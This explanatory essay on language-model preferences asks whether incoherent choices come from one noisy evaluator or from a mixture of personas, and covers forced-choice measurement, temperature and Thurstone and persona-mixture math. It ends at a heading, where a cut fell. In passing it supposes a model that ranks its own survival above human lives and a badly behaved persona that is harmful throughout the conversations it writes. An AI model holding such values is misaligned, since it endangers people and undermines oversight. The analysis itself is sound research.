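# Whether a language model's incoherent preferences come from a mixture of personas or from one noisy evaluator

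## How a language model's preferences are measured and when they are incoherent

When people ask a large language model many questions about which of two outcomes it prefers, its answers partly fit a single ranking of the outcomes and partly contradict it. Researchers disagree about where the contradictions come from. The model may have one set of values and make errors in applying it, or it may answer as several different characters, each with more consistent values of its own.

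Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) give an example in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B which of two people to sacrifice in dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. The model tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. No ranking of the three people agrees with all three choices.

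A "preference" in this research is a pattern in choices. Chawla and colleagues write that models behave as if they had preference orderings, but make no claim about the mechanism. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether people's preferences are states of mind that cause choices or only summaries of those choices (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Preferences*, 2006). A model's preferences are measured the same way on either view.

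### Forced choice and win rates

Most studies measure preferences with a forced choice, a question that makes the model pick one of two options. Several later studies adopted the version in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Its prompt introduces two options as observations about the state of the world and asks, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" It then lists Option A and Option B and tells the model to reply with only the letter. The options are short sentences, some trivial ("You receive a kayak") and some grave ("An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation"). *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks instead of outcomes, and the model chooses which of two tasks to complete.

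A model may answer the same question differently each time, so researchers ask it repeatedly and count the answers. They also swap the order of the options, because some models tend to pick the option labelled A or the one listed first, and without the swap this habit would look like a preference for an outcome.

Suppose a model picks a kayak over a pet parrot in 9 of 10 trials when the kayak is Option A, and in 7 of 10 when the kayak is Option B. The kayak's win rate, the share of trials in which the model chose it, is 16 out of 20, or 0.8. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) uses this design, with ten trials in each order.

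Chawla and colleagues add more controls. They use four wordings of each question, show each pair in both orders, label the options with random letters and discard any reply that matches neither label. Fifty items make 1,225 pairs, and the model judges each pair several times in each of the eight combinations of wording and order. When the model has to pick the funnier of two jokes, two of the four wordings begin by telling it that it is a professional comedian. This instruction may change which persona answers, so pooling the wordings could itself create a mixture of personas in the data. Partly for this reason, the researchers also analyse each combination of wording and order separately.

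Win rates near 0.5 are the hardest to interpret, because the win rate for one pair doesn't show which of several behaviors produced it. Mazeika and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car. It answered "A" in both orders of the options, so each outcome won half the time. When they raised the sum to $10,000, the model chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both orders. They conclude that the model answers "A" when it is indifferent. But a model that picked at random would also produce a win rate of 0.5, as would one that wrote half the time as a character who always wants the money and half the time as a character who always wants the car.

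### Temperature

Part of the variation between trials comes from a setting that the researcher controls. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token it knows, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The temperature, T, determines how strongly the draw favours high scores. If z(k) is the score of token k, then

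P(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T).

Suppose "A" and "B" are the only likely answers, and the score of "A" is higher by 1. The model then answers "A" with probability 0.62 at temperature 2, 0.73 at temperature 1 and 0.88 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so it gives the same answer every time whether its preference is 51 to 49 or 99 to 1.

Studies use different sampling temperatures. Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked each prompt ten times at temperature 1, Chawla and colleagues kept each model's default, and Ajayi and colleagues used temperature 0. If a model answers immediately at temperature 0, it should give the same answer all ten times it sees the options in the same order. An option's win rate should then be 0 or 1 if the model picks the same option in both orders, and 0.5 if swapping the order changes its choice.

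Repeated runs sometimes give different answers even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to the way servers group many users' requests into batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and a different order produces slightly different rounding. When two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one ranks first. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, are more susceptible because a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the reasoning. A changed answer at temperature 0 is therefore not, by itself, a sign that a different character has answered.

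Instead of counting answers, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) takes the probabilities of the two labels directly from the output of a model that answers immediately. An indifferent model with no bias towards either position should give each label a probability of one half. This method is less straightforward for a reasoning model, because the label probabilities depend on the reasoning that the model happened to write first.

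### Completeness, transitivity and utility

The standard of coherence comes from decision theory, the formal study of choice. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If preferences over a finite list of outcomes meet both conditions, one can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that A has a higher utility than B exactly when the chooser prefers A to B. Only the order of the numbers matters here, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as utilities of 100, 5 and 4.

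A model's preferences are incoherent when no single ranking of the outcomes can reproduce its choices. The simplest case is a cycle. A model that chooses a kayak over a parrot, the parrot over a cloud storage account, and the kayak over the storage account fits the utilities 3, 2 and 1. If it instead chooses the storage account over the kayak, the kayak needs a higher utility than the parrot, the parrot a higher one than the storage account, and the storage account a higher one than the kayak, which is impossible.

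Comparing three outcomes in pairs, with two possible answers per pair, allows eight patterns of answers. Six are rankings of the outcomes and two are cycles. A model that flipped a coin for every answer would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so a cycle is weak evidence of anything when each pair is asked only once. Win rates are more informative, but using them requires deciding how much error to allow. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) counts choices as fitting a ranking if, for every pair, the model picks the higher-ranked item with probability of at least λ, where λ is 0.5 in the lenient version and 0.9 in the strict one.

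Suppose A beats B in 70% of trials and B beats C in 60%. If A beats C in 55%, the ranking A, B, C passes the lenient test but fails the strict one. If C instead beats A in 70%, every possible ranking fails both tests. Whether preferences count as incoherent can depend on how strict the test is, but a clear cycle in the win rates fails at any setting of 0.5 or higher.

Completeness is harder to test this way, since the forced choice hides most failures of it. People sometimes cannot compare two outcomes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. A model that must reply with one letter will pick something, and the resulting win rate looks the same whether the model is indifferent or has no basis for comparison. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* uses a narrower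 definition of completeness that researchers can measure, the probability that the model's reply is one of the options offered.

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are a defect is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dealer 10 cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She has A again but is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades. Critics have questioned the argument's assumption that she will always pay for the next swap, however much she has already spent.

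### Incoherent, bad and changing values

Coherence does not make a model's values good. A model that always put its own survival above human lives could have a perfectly consistent ranking, while one that preferred a kayak to a parrot, the parrot to a storage account, and the storage account to the kayak would be incoherent but harmless. Ajayi and colleagues therefore set two separate conditions for trusting an agent. Its values should be reasonable, meaning within the range that a pluralistic society can accept, and they should be coherent. They argue that reasonable choices in every case tested are not enough, because without coherence those choices cannot be used to predict what the agent will do in a new case.

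A person who preferred tea last year and prefers coffee now has changed her preferences without contradicting herself. Similarly, a language model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed until someone trains it further, so a difference between two versions of a model counts as change, not incoherence. A model's answers can also vary with its context, which is everything it has read and written before it makes a choice, including any instructions and earlier conversation. To show incoherence, a tester should compare answers from the same version of the model and keep the context the same apart from the options themselves.

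### From text prediction to a default character

The idea that several characters could produce one model's answers comes from how developers build language models. In the first stage, pre-training, developers train a base model to predict how text continues, using books, news articles, code and online discussions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it too. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to account for what David wants. The paper uses the word "personas" for the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way, each with its own traits and values.

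In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the base model into a chat assistant. They give it dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, and adjust its parameters to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate and less harmful. Marks and colleagues view this stage as refining one of the many personas the base model can already write, a view they call the persona selection model. The Assistant becomes the default, but the model can still write as others. In their experiments, Gilg and colleagues treat the model's answers as the Assistant's when the prompt contains only the task. To get another persona, such as an "evil" one, they put a description of it before the task.

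Researchers can also look for preferences inside the network. As a model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe is a simple predictor, usually linear, that estimates some quantity from the activations. Gilg and colleagues, for example, estimate a task's utility as w·x + b, where x is the list of activations and w is a list of fitted weights. These weights define a direction in the space of activations. In steering, researchers add that direction to the activations while the model runs to test whether it changes the model's choices. A probe's accuracy can't establish this effect, because the probe can use information that the model never uses in choosing.

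### The two accounts

On the single-evaluator account, the model has one utility function and contradicts itself when it makes errors in applying that function. On the persona-mixture account, the model's choices come from several personas, each with its own utility function, and the choices contradict each other because different personas made them.

Mazeika and colleagues work within the single-evaluator account and argue that models' values become more coherent as the models get larger. Chawla and colleagues defend a view similar to the persona-mixture account. They propose that a model's choices combine several consistent rankings, but they do not claim that each ranking belongs to a character.

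The two accounts lead to different predictions about a model's next choice. Suppose a model chooses the kayak over the parrot in 70% of trials. If the other 30% are independent errors by a single evaluator, then seeing the model choose the parrot tells us almost nothing about its next answer. If instead a persona that likes parrots gave those answers and is still writing, its other preferences should show up in the rest of the conversation. Chawla and colleagues make a related point about users, who receive one sampled reply and not an average over thousands. A model could look moderate on average even if none of its individual conversations were.

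The targets of training would also depend on which explanation is right. Developers training a single noisy evaluator would try to correct its utility function and reduce its errors. With a mixture of personas, they would also need to know which personas are answering, how often, and in which contexts, because training could improve the average answer by making a badly behaved persona rarer without changing its values.

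## The single noisy evaluator

People make inconsistent comparisons even when there is a correct order. Someone who repeatedly lifts weights of 100 and 103 grams will sometimes judge the lighter one to be heavier. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a mathematical model of comparisons like these, and the single-evaluator account applies it to language models.

### Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model

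Thurstone's model gives each outcome a range of possible utilities instead of one fixed number. Whenever the chooser considers an outcome o, its utility U(o) is a new random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The mean represents the chooser's underlying valuation, and the variance represents how much that valuation fluctuates. The chooser picks the outcome with the higher draw. If the draws for x and y are independent, their difference is also normal, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). The probability of choosing x is therefore

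P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z.

Mazeika and colleagues estimate a separate mean and variance for every outcome. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a simpler version with σ = 1 for all outcomes, so only the gap between the means matters.

The Bradley–Terry model is a close relative. It gives each outcome a score θ, and

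P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ(x) − θ(y)))).

*Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) explains that both are random utility models, in which a chooser compares fixed qualities plus noise. They differ only in the shape of the noise. A language model that answers immediately at temperature 1 follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly if its score for each label equals the θ of the option the label stands for.

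Suppose outcomes A, B and C have means of 1, 0.5 and 0, and every σ is 0.5. The denominator in Thurstone's formula is then about 0.71. A beats B with probability Φ(0.71), or 0.76, and B beats C equally often. A beats C with probability Φ(1.41), or 0.92. A Bradley–Terry model that also gave 0.76 for the two closer pairs would give 0.91 for A over C. Telling the two models apart would therefore take a great many trials.

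Suppose a researcher asks about each pair once, with new draws each time. The model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.76 × 0.76 × 0.08, or about 0.046. It produces the opposite cycle with probability 0.24 × 0.24 × 0.92, or about 0.053. Its three answers therefore form a cycle about 10% of the time, even though the underlying utilities are ordered. If the researcher instead asks about each pair 11 times and takes the majority answer, the chance of a cycle falls below 0.1%.

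### Where the noise could come from

The formula doesn't specify what causes the noise. One source is random token sampling, which a lower temperature reduces. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the choices of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at several temperatures, and the mean utilities from different temperatures correlated above 0.99.

Pooling answers to different wordings can also make consistent choices look random, for example if a model always chose the kayak under one wording and always chose the parrot under another. Mazeika and colleagues checked for this by asking the same two models in seven languages, with typing errors, with different option labels and after long software engineering logs. The utilities correlated strongly across the versions, but a high correlation over a long list of outcomes doesn't rule out reversals between outcomes of similar utility.

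Unstable valuation is the source that Thurstone's formula describes most literally. In a person, a change of mood could cause it. A language model with fixed parameters computes the same scores whenever it reads the same context, apart from rounding differences, so its valuations can vary only with the text. A reasoning model might value a kayak differently after writing about storage space in one trial and summer holidays in another. Its valuation of the kayak could also depend on whether the alternative is a parrot or a car. Repeated trials can't average out this second kind of error, because it recurs every time the model sees the same pair.

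### What the account predicts

With normal noise, weak stochastic transitivity holds, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Φ exceeds 0.5 exactly when the number inside it is positive, so the outcome with the higher mean wins more than half the trials, whatever the variances. The majority choices therefore follow the order of the means and cannot form a cycle.

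Errors should be most common when utilities are close. With every σ at 0.5, the model picks the outcome with the lower mean in 44% of trials when the means differ by 0.1, 24% when they differ by 0.5, 8% when they differ by 1 and 0.2% when they differ by 2. Noise would therefore be a poor explanation for frequent contradictions between outcomes with very different utilities, such as a kayak and a global catastrophe.

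Errors on separate questions should also be unrelated, so an unusual choice of the parrot over the kayak should not help predict the next answer. With more trials, the average answers should converge to a single ranking.

Some of these predictions depend on the shape of the noise as well as on having a single evaluator. Makhijani and Ugander give the example of Efron's dice, four dice that are each numbered differently. Die A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with probability 2/3, even though the rolls are independent and each die has a fixed average. A single evaluator could produce cycles in the same way if its noise had a different shape for each outcome.

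A stricter test is strong stochastic transitivity. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) defines this to mean that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two win rates. The worked example passes, since 0.92 is more than 0.76. But suppose the means stay at 1, 0.5 and 0 while σ is 0.1 for A and B and 2 for C, so that the model is erratic only about C. Now A beats B almost always, B beats C in 60% of trials, and A beats C in only 69%. A single evaluator can therefore violate strong transitivity if it is noisier about some outcomes than others. It must still satisfy the weaker condition of moderate transitivity, which here requires A to beat C in more than 60% of trials. He and Natenzon (2023) prove that this condition is the only testable implication of a broad class of models that includes Thurstone's.

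The distinction matters for the most direct test of the account, in which Chawla and colleagues looked for violations of strong transitivity in seven open models. The models judged jokes, Moral Machine dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. The researchers measured how far win rates fell short of strong transitivity and compared the average shortfall with the shortfall in data simulated from a single noisy ranking. The real shortfall was larger for every model and task, even when the wording and order of the options were fixed. The typical excess ranged from 0.0002 to 0.09 on the scale of win rates. They conclude that no single noisy ranking can explain the choices.

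That conclusion is too broad. In their simulated evaluator, win rates depend only on the gap between two items' overall scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model and the equal-variance version of Thurstone's model. The test doesn't rule out the version of Thurstone's model that Mazeika and colleagues use, in which each outcome has its own variance. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared city populations, 13.8% of the triples that included Denver violated strong transitivity, against an average of 5.7%. Unequal noise would explain this if the model's judgments about Denver were unusually noisy. A true cycle in the win rates, such as the one GPT-OSS 20B seems to show among the athlete, the executive and the old woman, would be a more serious problem for the single-evaluator explanation, because normally distributed noise cannot produce it at any variance. The main test counts violations of strong transitivity,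 so it doesn't establish how common such cycles are.

### Evidence from fitted utilities

The main evidence for the account comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who studied the preferences of 18 open and five proprietary models over 500 outcomes. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of them. They began with a random selection, fitted Thurstone's model to the answers, and then asked about more pairs, favoring outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons. They repeated the fitting and questioning several times, and tested the fitted utilities on choices they had kept out of the fitting.

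The utilities predicted these held-out choices more accurately in larger models, which were also more decisive. The probability of a cycle among a randomly selected triple of outcomes fell with model size, to below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for coin flips and about 10% for the evaluator in the worked example.

We would expect this if a single evaluator became less noisy as models grew, but the result also depends on the list of outcomes. The list includes receiving $10, receiving $500,000 and an asteroid that devastates the Earth. Any sensible set of values will rank those three the same way, so a model has few chances to contradict itself when it compares three outcomes drawn at random. A list of outcomes that people disagree about would be a harder test.

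Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities inside the network. They gave a model one outcome at a time and trained linear probes on its activations to predict the mean and variance of the outcome's utility. The predictions improved with model size and in deeper layers. In the largest models, they accounted for choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. Because the model read each outcome alone, its activations must contain information about the outcome's value that doesn't depend on the alternative. This supports the idea of a common scale, although a probe alone can't show that the model uses that information to choose.

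Thurstone's model also fits the choices of newer language models well. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted it to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They used four sets of outcomes, one each on religions, animal species, countries and political policies. Across the 28 combinations of model and outcome set, the fitted utilities predicted between 89% and 100% of held-out choices, averaging 94%. Most of the outcomes involved saving a stated number of people or animals, which makes many comparisons easy. Accuracy was lowest for policies, the only set without such numbers, but was still 92%.

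### What variance in a model's errors can show

A different line of research measures inconsistency on tasks with correct answers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving unpredictably. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

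Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 60% of trials. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the average answer is 0.6. The squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16 and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the total error is 0.4. Variance makes up 60% of that error. If the model always gave the same wrong answer, variance would make up none of the error.

Hägele and colleagues usually took at least 30 samples per question, from models that included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks were science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The variance share rose with the length of the models' reasoning. Even among attempts at the same question, those with longer reasoning had a higher variance share, though their accuracy was similar. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their variance share fell on easy questions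 but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones.

These results complicate the claim that models become more coherent as they grow, but they measure something different from incoherent preferences. The variance share requires a correct answer, and there is no correct answer to whether a model should prefer a kayak or a parrot. A model could have a variance share of zero and still choose in cycles if it gave the same contradictory answers every time.

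Nor does a large variance share indicate where the variance comes from. If several personas produce a model's answers, the total variance has two components:

total variance = average variance within each persona + variance between the personas' average answers.

In the example above, a single evaluator that was right 60% of the time would have a variance of 0.24, all of it within one persona. Suppose instead that one persona always answers correctly and writes 60% of the answers, while another always answers wrongly and writes the rest. The variance is still 0.24, but all of it is between personas.

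Averaging answers doesn't distinguish the two explanations either. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of E answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E and the bias stayed the same. A single noisy evaluator would produce that result, but so would a mixture of personas if a persona were selected anew for each answer.

They expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. That follows more easily if the variance comes from independent noise. If a badly behaved persona wrote some conversations from beginning to end, the model's behaviour would vary a great deal between conversations but be consistently harmful within each of those the persona wrote.

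### Whether a good fit means much

Ajayi and colleagues object that it is easy to find a utility function that fits a fixed set of choices. This is true for three outcomes, where six of the eight possible patterns of answers fit a ranking. It is harder for 500 outcomes, where Thurstone's model has 1,000 parameters to fit up to 124,750 pairs. If the choices were random, the model would predict held-out ones no better than chance. The accuracy that Mazeika and colleagues report is therefore a real finding about the choices.

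A stronger version of the objection is that other processes also produce choices that a single utility function fits well. Suppose 70% of a model's answers come from a persona that ranks three outcomes A, B, C, and 30% from one that ranks them C, B, A. Neither persona makes errors. A then beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each in 70% of trials. A single evaluator whose utilities for A, B and C have means of 0.532, 0.5245 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.01, 0.01 and 1 produces the same three win rates to two decimal places. These variances are contrived, but they aren't needed to score well on the accuracy measure that Mazeika and colleagues use. That measure counts only whether the fitted utilities predict the majority choice, so any utilities that rank the outcomes A, B, C would score 100%.

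A statistical model can also predict a language model's choices well when the language model's ranking of outcomes is inconsistent. Ajayi and colleagues tested a simple statistical model on held-out choices. Given one trial in which a language model chose an outcome and one in which it did not, the statistical model scored the first trial higher about 92% of the time. Yet the same language models often reversed their preferences when an outcome improved in small steps.

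A harder test asks for the same preferences in different ways. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines whether six models' numerical answers to different kinds of question imply the same dollar value for an item. The study rejects full consistency for all six. The disagreements were often large relative to the price, and some reversed which of two offers was better. The method assumes that an item's value and an amount of money can be added together, so some of the failures may reflect that assumption. Even so, a ranking that fits one kind of question may not fit another.

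### Whether fitted utilities motivate behaviour

Another objection is that a model's utilities may describe its answers to questions about preference and little else. Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence against this when they asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. However, the models still only had to say what they would choose, without having to do anything to bring it about.

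*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences fitted to models' answers with the same models' choices in games. The comparison uses only the final round, where a player has no later moves to plan for. Predicted and observed results differed most consistently in the player's own monetary payoff.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. They asked seven models to write essays, grant proposal summaries and technical incident reports, and to translate Chinese into English. The prompt described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did each task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models then judged which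 text was better, without seeing the outcomes.

Over 8,400 such pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is not distinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage, and larger gaps in utility made no difference. The models could do better, since their text won 76.8% of the time when the researchers told them to make the greatest possible effort. When winning would fund something harmful, their texts won only 40.5% of the time against texts written with no outcome at stake, so the models were not simply ignoring the outcome.

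The null result has other possible explanations. Developers train chat models to write well whatever the purpose, which could weaken any link between the outcome and the quality of the work. The models might also have responded as if no sponsor would fund anything, although the effect of harmful outcomes makes this less likely. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models available, and they note that preferences could affect behaviour in other settings.

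Their findings are evidence against treating a fitted utility function as a set of goals that a model pursues. They are weaker evidence against the single-evaluator account, because that account is about how a model's choices fit together, and because a persona's utilities could also fail to motivate the persona. A small change of role did affect the writing. Texts by models told they were "world-class" at the task won 61.2% of the time against texts by models told they were "skilled".

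## The mixture of personas

On the persona-mixture account, a win rate is the weighted average of what several personas would choose:

P(x over y) = Σₖ πₖ Pₖ(x over y).

Here Pₖ(x over y) is the probability that persona k picks x over y. The persona weight πₖ is the probability that persona k is answering, and the weights add up to 1. A perfectly consistent persona picks the same option every time, so its Pₖ is 0 or 1 for every pair. A persona can also make errors, in which case Thurstone's model could describe its choices. The single-evaluator account is the special case with only one persona.

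Suppose a model answers as a canoeist with probability 0.7 and as a bird lover with probability 0.3. The canoeist picks a kayak over a parrot in 90% of trials and the bird lover does so in 20%. The kayak's win rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.69.

The account has some initial plausibility for base models, because they learn from text by very many people. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, apply a formula of the same form to these models. To predict the next remark in a dialogue without knowing who is speaking, a model has to average over the possible speakers, giving more weight to those who fit the text so far. Their formula averages over speakers in particular states, including emotions, beliefs and goals, so one person in two moods would count twice.

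### How consistent personas produce a cycle

Three personas are enough to make a model's pooled choices cycle, even if none of them ever makes an error. Give each a weight of one third:

| Persona's ranking | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Pooled win rate | A wins 2/3 | B wins 2/3 | C wins 2/3 |

A beats B and B beats C in most trials, but A beats C in only a third of them. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern among voters in the eighteenth century. A single evaluator with normally distributed noise cannot produce this pattern.

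How often a researcher sees a cycle depends on whether she asks about the three pairs in separate conversations or in one. If she asks about each pair once in its own conversation, a different persona may answer each time, and the three answers form a cycle with probability 8/27 + 1/27, or one third. In a single conversation, the answers never form a cycle if the same persona gives all three.

The weights don't have to be equal for the majority choices to form a cycle, but each must be below one half. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, in the order of the table, A beats B in 80% of trials, B beats C in 80% and A beats C in 60%, so the majority choices follow the first persona's ranking. With any number of personas, if one has more than half the weight and makes no errors, the model chooses that persona's preferred option in most trials for every pair.

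The mixture account can explain less about chat models, because developers train them to write as the Assistant nearly all the time. If the Assistant has a consistent ranking and more than half the weight, rare personas can change the win rates but cannot make the majority choices cycle. Those choices could cycle only if no persona had more than half the weight, the Assistant's own preferences were inconsistent, or the weights changed between questions.

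### Whether the persona persists

The mixture formula gives the win rate for one pair but does not specify how long a persona lasts. In the simplest version, one persona answers throughout a conversation, and another may answer in the next. Suppose a researcher asks the kayak question twice in the same conversation. The canoeist gives the same answer both times with probability 0.82, and the bird lover with probability 0.68, so the two answers match in 78% of conversations. If a single evaluator picked the kayak with probability 0.69 and erred independently each time, its answers would match in only 57%.

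Kang and colleagues describe a consequence of this version for simulated people. A short description, such as an age and a job, fits many people, so if a model invents further traits in two separate runs, the two sets will probably conflict. They argue that this conflict is not an error by the model, because each run has picked out a different group of the people who fit the description. They recommend putting a long life story in the context to get something close to one person.

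Personas might also switch within a context. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of redrawing its persona, with the same weights, before each question. Answers to two consecutive kayak questions then agree in 74% of conversations, and answers ten questions apart agree in 59%. If the model redrew its persona before every question, answers would agree in 57% of conversations at any distance, as they do for the single evaluator. Fast switching therefore removes the correlation between answers that would reveal a mixture, although the pooled win rates can still cycle.

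A more flexible version lets the weights depend on the whole prompt, q, so that πₖ becomes πₖ(q). Telling a model that it is a professional comedian, as Chawla and colleagues did in some of their joke comparisons, could give more weight to a persona with a comedian's taste. Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) use this version in *R²A* to explain why one persona prompt can help on some tasks and hurt on others. They told a model to act as an accountable professional, who asks for missing information and admits what cannot be done. Its scores rose on some tests, barely moved on others and fell on several. In their formula, the prompt and the task determine the probabilities of different persona states, and the state then determines how the model carries out the task. They present the formula as a description of behaviour and do not assume that the network has separate parts for the two steps.

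If the weights on the personas can change with the pair of outcomes, two personas can reproduce any win rates. Suppose one ranks the outcomes A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A. If the first always answers when the choice is between A and B or between B and C, and the second always answers when it is between A and C, the language model's choices form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A every time. No data on these choices could count against a mixture model this flexible. A testable version has to restrict the weights, for example by letting them vary with the instructions but not with the outcomes on offer.

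### When the answer is a single letter

A standard language model does not pick a persona at the start of each conversation. Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the text so far determines the network's state, so randomness enters only when the system samples a token.

His example is a guessing game. A user tells the model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and to reply only "DONE". After several turns of questions, the user asks for the number. Suppose the temperature is 0 until the last question and higher for the reply. Repeated games may end in different numbers, but the network's state was identical in all of them until the number was sampled, so the model cannot have chosen a different number in each game beforehand.

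The same reasoning applies to a forced choice, where the model has to reply with one letter. When it picks the letter, it has not yet written anything as any persona, and every trial with the same prompt reaches the same state. If that state gives the kayak a probability of 0.69, the figure might already combine a canoeist's preference with a bird lover's, or it might come from one evaluator that slightly favours the kayak. We can't tell which from the sampled letter, or from a thousand more drawn from the same probability.

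The mixture formula still has a meaning here, as a description of what the model will write next. If the model treats its own reply as evidence about who is speaking, the weights change by Bayes' rule:

new πₖ = πₖ Pₖ(reply) / P(reply).

If the model answers "kayak", the canoeist's weight rises from 0.7 to 0.63/0.69, or 0.91. If it answers "parrot" instead, the weight falls to 0.07/0.31, or 0.23. A persona therefore "persists" when the text so far has made it likely, and it may take several answers before one persona clearly dominates.

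For one-letter answers, the win rate equals the weighted average of the personas' choices only at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the kayak's win rate rises from 69% to 83%. At temperature 0 it is 100%, and the bird lover's preference disappears from the data. In the three-persona example, each win rate of 2/3 also becomes 100% at temperature 0, so the model's choices form a perfect cycle on every run. Three consistent personas whose preferences the network has pooled could therefore produce a cycle that looks like the work of one thoroughly confused evaluator.

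Personas have more opportunity to diverge when a model reasons in writing before it answers, because two trials can differ from the first few words. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) tracked how likely a model was to give each possible answer as it wrote, and found that its eventual answer, right or wrong, settled before it appeared in the text. This is evidence that the model commits to an answer early, but a single evaluator could also commit early.

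### Variation within and between personas

The law of total variance gives an exact formula for the variation within and between personas when a model chooses between two options. Count the kayak as 1 and the parrot as 0. Let pₖ be persona k's probability of picking the kayak, and p the pooled probability. Then

p(1 − p) = Σₖ πₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) + Σₖ πₖ (pₖ − p)².

For the canoeist and the bird lover together, the total variance is 0.69 × 0.31, or 0.214. The variance within personas is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.111, and the variance between them is the remaining 0.103. So nearly half the variance comes from which persona answers, and the rest comes from the personas' own errors.

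A researcher who asks the question once in each of a thousand conversations can estimate only the total variance. To separate its parts, she needs several answers from each conversation. If one persona answers throughout a conversation and its errors are independent, the covariance between two answers to the same question equals the variance between personas, 0.103. For a single evaluator with independent errors, the covariance is zero. Over many similar questions, the share of answers favouring boats would be near 90% in some conversations and near 20% in others if personas were mixed, while for a single evaluator it would stay near 69% in all of them. However, a model can read its earlier answers and may repeat them to be consistent, which complicates the test.

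Researchers can calculate such a split directly when they assign the personas. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, each with a neutral prompt and with four prompts that made it utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic or corporate. The 25 combinations of model and prompt judged one another's replies against a written list of values. The persona prompt accounted for 79% of the variance in the resulting scores and the choice of model for 21%.

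The 79% figure shows how far a prompt can move a model's behaviour, but it depends on which prompts the researchers picked. Five nearly identical personas would have produced a much smaller share. The figure also measures differences between prompts, whereas the persona-mixture account has to explain why one model contradicts itself when the prompt stays the same.

### From simulators to the persona selection model

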